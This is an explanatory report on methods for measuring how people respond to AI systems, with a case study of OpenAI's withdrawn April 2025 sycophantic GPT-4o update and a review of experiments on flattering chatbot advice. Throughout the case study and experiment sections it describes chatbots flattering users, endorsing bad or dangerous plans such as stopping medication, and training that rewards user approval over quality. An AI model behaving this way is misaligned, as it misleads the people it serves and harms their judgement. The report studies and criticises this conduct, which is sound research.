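# How People Respond to AI Systems, and How That Evidence Should Guide AI Safety Decisions

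## What is measured, and with which methods

Researchers study whether people are willing to use AI systems, how users rate the ones they have tried, and how users' beliefs, decisions, habits and mood change afterwards. Most of the methods come from psychology, economics and the study of human-computer interaction. The companies that build the systems hold much of the data, because they record what their users type and click.

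Developers and regulators judge whether a model is safe largely from tests of the model alone, in which someone sends it a prompt and grades the reply. Such tests can show that a reply contains an insult or a recipe for a poison. But *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that such tests cannot show how a reply affects the person who reads it, so a grader who spots manipulative language still does not know whether it changed anybody's decision. Evidence about how people respond can show these effects, but it is scarce (about 9% of papers at two leading AI conferences from 2021 to 2023 involved human data). It can also mislead, as OpenAI found when it had to withdraw a ChatGPT update that users had liked.

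### Acceptance, evaluation and response

Everyday talk about whether people "like" AI conflates acceptance, evaluation and response. Acceptance is whether people are willing to use an AI system or tolerate others using it. Evaluation is how users rate a system's quality, helpfulness, likeability or trustworthiness. Response is how contact with the system changes people.

A hypothetical chatbot advises people who have fallen behind on their bills. When a pollster describes it to a sample of adults, only 30% say they would take money advice from it. When the company asks its users to rate it, they give it 4.6 stars out of 5. A university team then recruits 400 people in debt and gives 200 of them the chatbot and the other 200 nothing. Three months later, 80 people in the chatbot group have missed a payment, compared with 50 in the other group.

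So the public is wary of the chatbot, its users rate it highly, and it makes their finances worse. All of these findings can be correct at once. Most of the poll's respondents had never tried the product, while the star ratings came from people who had chosen it and kept using it. Perhaps the chatbot is so warm and reassuring that people stop opening letters from the bank. A manager who saw only the ratings would expand the service, and a minister who saw only the poll might conclude that hardly anyone would use it and that it needed no regulation. A different system could irritate its users and still get their bills paid.

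Researchers use "trust" for both a feeling and an action. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and separates trust, the attitude, from reliance, the behaviour of taking the advice. A person can distrust a system and still have to rely on it. More reliance is not always better, so safety researchers usually want to know about appropriate reliance, which is following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and a trust score does not measure that.

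### What surveys can establish

Willingness is a state of mind, so the cheapest way to learn about it is to ask people. A survey with a well-drawn sample also represents a whole country, including people who have never used the product, unlike an experiment on volunteers.

Whether a poll finds that most Americans or only a minority view AI negatively depends heavily on the question it asks. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that in June 2026, 52% of US adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9% felt more excited. In the survey described in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade, and 17% expected a positive one. In a Bentley University and Gallup poll, nearly four in ten saw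 more harm than good in AI, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

Trends in answers to a single question are safer to interpret, but they still need care. Pew's figure for "more concerned" was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, rose to 52% in 2023, and has stayed within two points of that since. The Bentley-Gallup figure, by contrast, rose from 31% in a single year. The two polls therefore differ on whether Americans became more negative about AI in the past year. Many respondents also have no settled view. Pew's Eileen Yam told 80,000 Hours that on some AI questions around a fifth of people choose "not sure" when they have the option, and that her team avoids terms such as "algorithmic bias".

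Surveys are much weaker when they ask people about their own condition. Self-report is what people say about their state or performance, as opposed to what someone observes. It is often the best available measure of loneliness or regret, for which psychologists have built and checked questionnaires, but there are usually better measures of skill, speed or money. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such trials, warns that people may overstate their satisfaction with AI tools to seem up to date, or understate their use for fear of looking dependent. People can also be sincerely wrong. A user of the debt chatbot may well believe that things are going better when they are not.

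### Correlation, cause and random assignment

Suppose a survey finds that people who use the debt chatbot every day owe more than people who never use it. This is a correlation, meaning that the two things occur together. The chatbot may be driving people into debt, but deep debt may equally lead people to use the chatbot, or losing a job may produce both the debt and the free time to chat. Surveying more people would give a more precise estimate of the correlation, but it would not show which explanation is correct.

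In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the AI system. With enough participants, the two groups will be alike on average in income, temperament and every other respect, including those that nobody thought to measure. If the groups differ afterwards by more than chance would explain, access to the system caused the difference. Without random assignment, a study can overstate the system's benefits, because early adopters of AI tend to be more skilled or more motivated than other people and would have done better anyway.

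Many behavioural experiments use a short task. Participants, often recruited online, chat with an AI system for a few minutes or read its advice, and the researchers record whether they then change an answer, donate money when the AI recommends it, or give away personal information. Because everyone faces the same task, the researchers can vary one feature, such as how flattering the advice is, and hold the rest constant.

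Even in a randomised trial, a team that measures twenty unrelated outcomes, none of which the AI affects, has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result at the customary 5% threshold. To guard against this, researchers can preregister the study by publishing what they will measure and how they will analyse it before they collect data, so that readers can tell which tests were planned. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for preregistration, an open account of every departure from the plan, and a threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would cut the 64% to about 10%. This strictness is warranted because only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences hold up when other teams test them on new data, and the effects in those repeat studies are typically less than half as large as the original ones.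 A strikingly large effect from a single trial of one chatbot is therefore probably an overestimate.

### How to read an odds ratio

Studies of yes-or-no outcomes often report an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of people to whom it happened divided by the number to whom it did not. The odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in the other. For the invented debt trial:

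| Group | Missed a payment | Missed none | Odds of missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| With chatbot | 80 | 120 | 80 ÷ 120 = 0.67 |
| Without chatbot | 50 | 150 | 50 ÷ 150 = 0.33 |

The odds ratio is 0.67 ÷ 0.33, or 2. A value of 1 would mean no difference between the groups, and a value below 1 would mean fewer missed payments with the chatbot. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, is 1.3 to 3.1, so it is fairly clear that the chatbot did harm, but uncertain how much.

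An odds ratio of 2 means roughly "twice as likely" only when the event is rare. Here, the share of people who missed a payment rose from 25% to 40%, which is 1.6 times as many. An odds ratio of 2 also describes a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. That is one additional case per 10,000 people, compared with 15 per 100 for the debt chatbot. People making safety decisions therefore need the plain counts as well as the ratio.

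### Field studies, and what realism costs

Field studies follow people as they use real products. The most common kind inside companies is the A/B test, in which the company randomly gives users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Few methods give stronger evidence of cause, because an A/B test assigns users randomly, under natural conditions and often in very large numbers. Its weakness is that companies generally compare what their servers already log, and much of that consists of approval signals, which are any records that a user liked an output, such as a thumbs-up, a preference between two answers, or a return visit. An A/B test of the debt chatbot could show conclusively that the warmer version brings people back more often, but it would not show whether they missed payments unless the company got that data from the bank.

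Researchers also analyse usage records, which show what people do with a system at a scale that exposes rare problems. If a harm affects one user in a thousand, a study with 110 participants has about one chance in ten of including even a single case, whereas a million users would include about a thousand. Chat logs are therefore well suited to measuring prevalence, the share of users or conversations in which a problem occurs. However, they are poor evidence of cause, for the same reason that surveys are, and they don't record what happens after the chat ends. Ibrahim and colleagues add that developers hold the fullest logs, while the public collections come from self-selected users. One remedy is to pair the logs with surveys of the same users over time.

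*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who had run experiments on how AI access changes human performance. The studies they discussed had a median size of 110 participants. The researchers said that every design involves a trade-off. Short, tightly controlled sessions isolate the effect of the AI but may not resemble real use. Longer studies in workplaces or classrooms resemble it better, but participants share tips across groups, people in the comparison group use chatbots on their phones, and the developer updates the model partway through without notice. One interviewee, worried about the artificial tasks in a cybersecurity study, asked of an unrealistic result, "who cares about the uplift that's given?" Another warned that researchers who test one route to harm and find nothing have not ruled out the routes they didn't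 test.

Participants also know whether they are talking to an AI, so there is no equivalent of a placebo, and some of the measured effect may come from what people expect AI to do for them. The most practical suggestion from the interviews is that companies coordinate staged feature releases with academics, so that people still waiting for a feature could serve as a comparison group. Companies often stage releases anyway, so this would add little cost.

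### Whether the measure fits its name

Good randomisation does not make up for a bad outcome measure. A measure has construct validity if it captures what it is supposed to measure. A "writing quality" score, for example, lacks construct validity if it only reflects word count. Social scientists routinely worry about this, while computer scientists, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), more often ask whether a system meets a metric fixed in advance and don't question the choice of metric. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that testing generative AI is a social science measurement problem, and that people with different kinds of expertise should be able to dispute the concepts being measured before anyone computes a score.

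If the makers of the debt chatbot measure "financial wellbeing" by asking users "how confident do you feel about your money?", the chatbot can appear to improve financial wellbeing in a perfectly run trial just by making users feel more confident. Similarly, a company may count a thumbs-up as a measure of "helpfulness", but the thumbs-up shows only that the user was pleased at that moment, not whether the answer helped.

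### An older tradition: predicting adoption

Long before chatbots, researchers had a well-developed way of measuring what users think of office software. They worried that employers were buying computer systems that employees did not use. *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) proposed that two beliefs largely determine whether people use a system: how much they think it will improve their performance, and how little effort they think it will take. This became known as the technology acceptance model, in which these beliefs predict the intention to use a system, and the intention predicts use.

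Davis wrote questionnaire items for each belief, tested them in two studies with a total of 152 users and four programs, and reduced them to six per belief. Perceived usefulness had a correlation of 0.63 with current use and 0.85 with expected future use, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Ease of use had lower correlations, 0.45 and 0.59, and Davis's analysis suggested that it may affect use mainly by making a program seem more useful. These correlations are strong for a short questionnaire, but users reported their own current use and predicted their own future use, so both halves of each correlation came from the same people's opinions. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* describes a stricter test, with an electronic mail system and a record of actual use 15 weeks later. The model predicted intentions well, but self-reported use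 appeared to be a doubtful substitute for recorded use.

Even a perfect version of the model would predict only adoption, because it has no term for how use affects the user. "Useful" in the model means that people believe the system helps them, so the debt chatbot would score highly on both usefulness and ease of use. If anything, a high score should make a safety team more attentive, since a harmful product does more damage as more people adopt it. Acceptance also matters for safety because a protective system can't help people who refuse to use it, but it is only one of several considerations and a poor substitute for the others.

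A company or government that wants to act on evidence about people usually has a mix of poll results, ratings, click counts, chat logs and perhaps a trial. These were gathered for different purposes and may conflict. For each case, we need to decide which of these data should change a safety decision, and how. They might justify stopping a release, altering the model or prioritizing one risk over another, or they might only show that a better study is needed.

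## The ChatGPT update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

Before OpenAI updated ChatGPT in April 2025, users in an A/B test liked the new version, but some of the company's expert testers felt that something was off. OpenAI released the update, then began to withdraw it three days later because the chatbot had started to flatter people and endorse bad and sometimes dangerous ideas. Researchers call this sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than is warranted.

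Two accounts cover the episode in detail. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), appeared a week after the release and is the better source on training, review and dates. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation published in November, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous. It is the better source on internal disagreements and commercial goals, which OpenAI wrote little about.

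### How an approval signal can change a model

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI had issued five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, engineers took a model that had learned to predict text, trained it on examples of ideal answers, and then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring process rates them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

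In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from people's judgements. People cannot rate every answer during training, so developers usually collect a large set of ratings and train a second model to predict them. The chatbot then learns to give answers that the second model predicts people would rate highly, including answers people like for bad reasons. This risk was well known by 2025. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a 2022 study in which Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, found that such training did not remove sycophancy and might encourage it.

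The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

In a hypothetical example, a company has careful graders score two candidate models on quality and uses clicks from users to measure approval.

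| | Quality | Approval | Score at 80% quality, 20% approval | Score at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.725 |

Model A ranks higher when quality gets 80% of the weight, but model B overtakes it when that weight drops below 60%. At equal weights, B therefore ranks higher even though it gives worse answers.

This can happen even if nobody turns the quality signal down. Suppose quality counts for four points and approval for one, which gives the 80–20 split. If an engineer adds a thumbs-up signal worth three points that rewards the same things as the old approval signal, quality still counts for four points, but that is now only half of the total. The engineer may think of this as adding information. Real training also has more chances to go wrong than a choice between two finished models, because it repeatedly adjusts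 one model towards whatever scores better.

User ratings are still useful. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, even if a thumbs-up shows only that the user was pleased.

This signal's contribution to the April problem is less certain than retellings suggest. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", wrote that each change "may have played a part", and added that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. The post-mortem does not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal and comparing the results, which would be the direct test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, writing that teams examined what went into the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. It is also unclear how new the practice was. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*,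 was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using thumbs data in this way for the first time. But OpenAI's initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes such clicks as a routine part of shaping its models.

### Release and rollback

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure inside OpenAI by April 2025. For the spring update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, chose the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave these to some users in an A/B test. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

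All the measures OpenAI lists for its A/B tests are approval signals. The update had also trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so the test partly measured how well that training had worked, and a good result was to be expected. Neither account gives the number of users in the test, its length or the size of HH's lead, so outsiders cannot tell whether users preferred HH strongly or only slightly.

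OpenAI also ran automated tests of mathematics, coding and chat performance, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests, which could block a release, mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide. None of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

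The remaining check was hands-on testing, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Experienced staff talk to a new model at length and judge whether it behaves as it should. Members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI had to weigh these "subjective flags", as it called them, against the update's good test results. It launched the update, citing the positive signals from users, and a week later described this as "the wrong call".

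The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Complaints started almost at once. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Another said they planned to stop taking medication, and the reply began "I am so proud of you", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025). By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, because this was the quickest way to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

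### Where the two accounts differ

The accounts agree on this sequence, but they differ on whether anyone had identified the problem before the launch. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both statements could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. If nobody had recognised the problem, OpenAI mainly needed a better test. But if that team had recognised it and lost the argument, a new test would help only if a bad result could stop a launch.

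The reporters also give return visits a much larger role than OpenAI does. The post-mortem lists "usage patterns" among other metrics without discussing them further. The employees' statements are good evidence that the company tracked return visits and that HH did well on them, but weaker evidence that return visits decided the choice of HH, since it also won on preferences. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the newspaper that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Usefulness is one reason people return, but they may also return because the chatbot flatters them.

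The most serious difference concerns the version that OpenAI restored, which the company described as having "more balanced" behaviour. According to the investigation, it was a late-March version called GG that was also sycophantic, and OpenAI chose it because going further back would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, which supports this account. So the rollback removed the most obvious flattery, but a milder form stayed in the default model for months.

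Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases show a problem that needed investigation, but not how often ChatGPT caused a crisis or which version was responsible. HH, the withdrawn update, was in general use for only a few days. Several randomised experiments have measured how flattery affects people and found harm.

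### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI initially blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. This was a weak remedy on its own, because HH also did better on daily returns, which reflect more than a momentary reaction, and because people can stay satisfied for a long time with something that is bad for them.

The changes in the post-mortem were more substantial. OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and faults of personality, as grounds to block a launch. It committed to applying this release gate based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also began adding sycophancy tests to its review, planned an optional early phase for users who want to give direct feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with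 their known limitations.

Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. The testers were right in this case, but one correct warning is little evidence of how reliable such warnings are. OpenAI has not published how often its testers had doubts about earlier updates that turned out fine. The Model Behavior team was also not a neutral judge of warmth, since over the years it had helped make ChatGPT less cautious and robotic and more like an empathetic friend. When testers are uneasy, it is probably sensible to delay the launch until someone has measured the suspected fault. In this case, a few hundred prompts that invited flattery might have been enough to do that.

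OpenAI did build such a test. In August, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reported that the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to elicit them had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. Because the prompts were meant to provoke sycophancy, those figures do not measure how common it is in ordinary use. The company also acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can reduce user satisfaction. After the rollback, experts had told Fortune (2025) that the problem affected the whole industry and had no easy fix.

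### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o, the model it replaced, from ChatGPT the same day. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, found that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest single complaint in OpenAI's question-and-answer session on Reddit. Users called the new model cold and robotic, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*, OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer, with more phrases such as "good question" and "great start", and said that internal tests showed no increase in flattery.

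Making a model warmer without making it more flattering is difficult. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper by Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher, which reports that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

The protesters, who gathered under the hashtag #Keep4o, had several grievances. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) identifies two main sources of resistance: people had built GPT-4o into their work, and many had formed an emotional bond with it. It also found that the forced removal turned private grievances into a protest about fairness and choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts by theme. About 15% described experiences with GPT-4o, and about as many discussed OpenAI's response and whether users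 could trust the company. Many of the protesters might have objected much less if OpenAI had given them notice and let them keep the old model for a while.

"Cold" may also have been an inaccurate description of GPT-5. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, disputes in its title that the newer ones had lost empathy. Most people may not have had a strong preference. When Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings to AI developers, had evaluators compare the two models in conversation, 48% preferred GPT-4o, 43% preferred GPT-5 and 9% rated them equal. The size of the protest on social media was a poor guide to the opinion of ChatGPT's users as a whole.

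Commercial pressure pushed in the same direction as the protest. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", an internal alert about competition. He told staff that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The same month, Altman announced that ChatGPT could be more of a friend again, saying the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Six months after the rollback, OpenAI again had a target for usage, although it now had sycophancy tests that might catch a repeat of HH.

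When OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. It had used the protesters' feedback in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people adjust warmth and enthusiasm. But OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, so if the 0.1% figure counts everyone, most of the people in it could not have chosen the model. And 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered about 800 million in late 2025, would be 800,000 people. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users were attached enough to the model to start building their own versions.

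OpenAI now gives more warning. The Decoder (2026) reports notice periods of 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3, another older model. This responds to the protesters' complaint about choice without making any model more flattering.

Current models are still sycophantic. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them in September 2026, using 390 scenarios that invite flattery and 110 in which the user deserves support. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of the flattery scenarios. When instructed to put accuracy first, it failed only 3.1% of them, but its failure rate in the support scenarios rose from 0.9% to 15.5% because it withheld encouragement that people had earned. The other seven models showed the same pattern to varying degrees. The users who found GPT-5 cold may therefore have noticed a real drawback of suppressing flattery, which a company that tests only for sycophancy would miss. The study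 also found that 94% of the sycophancy failures it cited came after the first reply, so tests that use a single question and answer will miss most of them.

### Which user data to believe

User data revealed the mistake within two days of the full release, although a common reading of the April episode is that user data misled OpenAI and that the company should have trusted its experts. The A/B test was probably correct that people liked HH, but OpenAI was wrong to treat this as evidence that HH was better.

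The complaints were more useful because people posted the model's replies with them. Anyone could read the response about medication and see what was wrong with it, without knowing how many users felt the same way. Someone who hears that their business plan is brilliant may reasonably believe it, but has reason to doubt it after seeing public posts in which hundreds of strangers received the same praise. Some users also deliberately tested the model with absurd ideas, which people in an A/B test have little reason to do.

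Praise can also be evidence of a problem, and complaints are not always a reliable guide. One of the earliest warnings came in March 2025, when Altman and other executives received enthusiastic emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. These people would have appeared on a dashboard as satisfied daily users, but Altman had staff look into the emails because of their content. Users complained about flattery in April and demanded the return of a more flattering model in August, so a company that simply gave way to the loudest group would have reversed itself within four months. There was also no comparable outcry against GG, the milder version, although it was the default for much longer.

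Complaints and messages therefore help find faults, but they are a poor way to estimate how common those faults are. For that, a company has to turn the examples into a test or search a representative sample of conversations, as OpenAI later did to estimate how many users were in distress. OpenAI already has such a test for factual errors. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from conversations in which users had flagged a mistake, with identifying details removed. The users' objections only select the test cases, and graders then check whether the new model repeats the mistake or makes another one. The company warns that the resulting error rates are much higher than those in ordinary use. Such a test is harder to build for sycophancy, because people who enjoy being flattered have little reason to flag it. OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance avoid this problem by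 simulating users in long conversations and grading every reply against a written policy, whether or not a real user would have liked it.

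## Experiments on flattering AI advice

OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 measured whether users liked the flattering update, but not how the flattery affected them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) measures both in the same people. It compares how readily chatbots and humans approve of someone's behaviour, then tests how that approval affects people in the middle of a quarrel. Participants who got the flattering chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also gave the chatbot better ratings.

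### How often chatbots take the user's side

The paper is about "social sycophancy", which means approving of the user's actions, views or self-image, as distinct from agreeing with a factual mistake. For example, if a user writes that they think they did something wrong and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them, it has flattered the user by contradicting them.

Cheng and colleagues assembled 11,587 messages and tested 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Another language model judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the action 39% of the time. Cheng and colleagues' main result is that the models did so 49% more often, though the text gives 48% for this set of messages. These figures seem to be percentage points rather than relative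 increases, because the paper's chart shows each model's distance from the 39%. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions, more than twice the human rate.

These rates leave out replies that took no clear side. The median model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 requests. So chatbots often avoid judging the user, but when they do judge, they are usually favourable. In a set of 6,560 statements about harmful conduct, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, models endorsed an average of 47% of the statements on which they took a side. The median model took a side on only 1,432, so a typical model endorsed roughly a tenth of the full set.

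The remaining 2,000 messages came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes a case in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer explained that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

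The human rate for these posts is 0% only because the researchers picked posts where readers had voted that the author was in the wrong. Some readers presumably sided with the author. These posts also can't be used to test whether a model condemns people who did nothing wrong, which is a real risk when developers suppress flattery.

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a July letter in *Science*, Meng (2026) accepted the experimental results but questioned the comparison with humans, because highly rated comments from strangers may not resemble real social life, in which people flatter each other too. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single comparison is ideal, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and neutral outsiders. They defended the use of strangers with no stake in the dispute, since many users expect a chatbot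 to be a neutral outsider. They had obtained similar results with paid online judges but left open how close friends would compare.

Meng is probably right that the gap would shrink if the comparison were with friends. But people know that their friends are partial, whereas participants in the experiments often called the flattering model "objective" or "fair". The objection also doesn't apply to the experiments, because they compare people who received different replies and don't need a human baseline.

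### One conversation about a quarrel

The three preregistered experiments had 2,405 participants, all in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute described in one of four Reddit-style posts, each written by someone whose behaviour readers had condemned and GPT-4o had approved. They read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or sided with the readers, and then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. They also rated how right they felt and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

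One of these experiments (804 people) also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. In the other (801 people), some participants were told that a human had written the reply. In the live-chat experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. The endorsing model approved about as often as commercial chatbots do.

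The table gives the estimated effect of flattery in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Hypothetical, tone varied | Hypothetical, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction of being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
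| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these effects remain statistically significant after correction for testing several outcomes. The live chat is the best guide to real use, and its effects on judgement are at most half the size of those in the tone experiment, possibly because people hold firmer views about their own quarrels than about imagined ones. In the live chat, conviction rose by about 25% (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26 points) and willingness to repair fell by about 10% (0.22 to 0.75 points). That fall of about half a point out of seven is modest, but a single short conversation produced it, and many people now take such problems to a chatbot.

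Willingness is also only an intention, and the study's closest measure of behaviour was the messages that participants wrote to the other person. Of those who had received the disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their messages, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. That analysis was exploratory, and the study did not establish whether anyone apologised in real life or whether the effect lasted beyond the session.

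In the hypothetical disputes, readers had already judged the author to be wrong, so participants who became more convinced that they were right were more mistaken. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, and some participants in the live chat were presumably in the right. For them, the disapproving model may have been the harmful one, because it could persuade them to apologise for something that was not their fault. The live chat therefore shows that flattery influences people, but the evidence that it misleads them comes more from the hypothetical disputes.

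### Why warmth and labels matter less than content

Neither a warm tone nor the belief that an AI had written the reply made a detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, although participants gave lower ratings to replies they believed an AI had written. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, which may explain part of their effect.

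*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) later tested whether a warning would help. In the experiment, 2,800 people discussed a dispute with a sycophantic model for eight turns. Some saw no label, while others saw a banner saying that the chatbot was an AI, a warning about sycophancy, or that warning with a description of the harms of sycophancy. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. A company that tested such a warning by surveying its users could therefore wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

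Research on political opinions also suggests that content matters more than tone. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, participants discussed gun control with an unmodified GPT-4o, a version that validated their views or a version that challenged them, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

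*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points, while a challenging one reduced extremity by 2.28 points. These shifts are small. People also came away with a higher opinion of their own intelligence and empathy. They preferred the validating chatbot and considered it unbiased, but saw the challenging one as highly biased. Users surveyed about bias would therefore have given the better rating to the chatbot that presented one side of the argument.

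The last of these experiments tested the effects of one-sided facts and validation separately. One-sided facts made participants' views more extreme, while validation made the chatbot more enjoyable. This is encouraging for developers because it suggests that a chatbot could present both sides and remain pleasant, though users might not rate it as highly.

### Compared with what?

The live-chat experiment compared a model that endorsed people with one that disapproved of them. It had no neutral model and no group that thought the conflict over alone, so some or all of the difference between the two groups could come from disapproval making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. They also suggest that flattery may leave users worse off than if they had never asked for advice, but none of their experiments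 tested that.

Later studies made some of the missing comparisons. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng, reports five studies. It compared sycophantic AI with an impartial version that offered several perspectives, and followed some users for three weeks. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had people work out a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. An unmodified chatbot had the same effect as one instructed to give examples that confirmed the user's guess, and users became more confident. People who were shown random examples of the true rule saw numbers that contradicted their expectations. In the gun-control experiment, however, the unmodified GPT-4o did not significantly increase the extremity of people's views.

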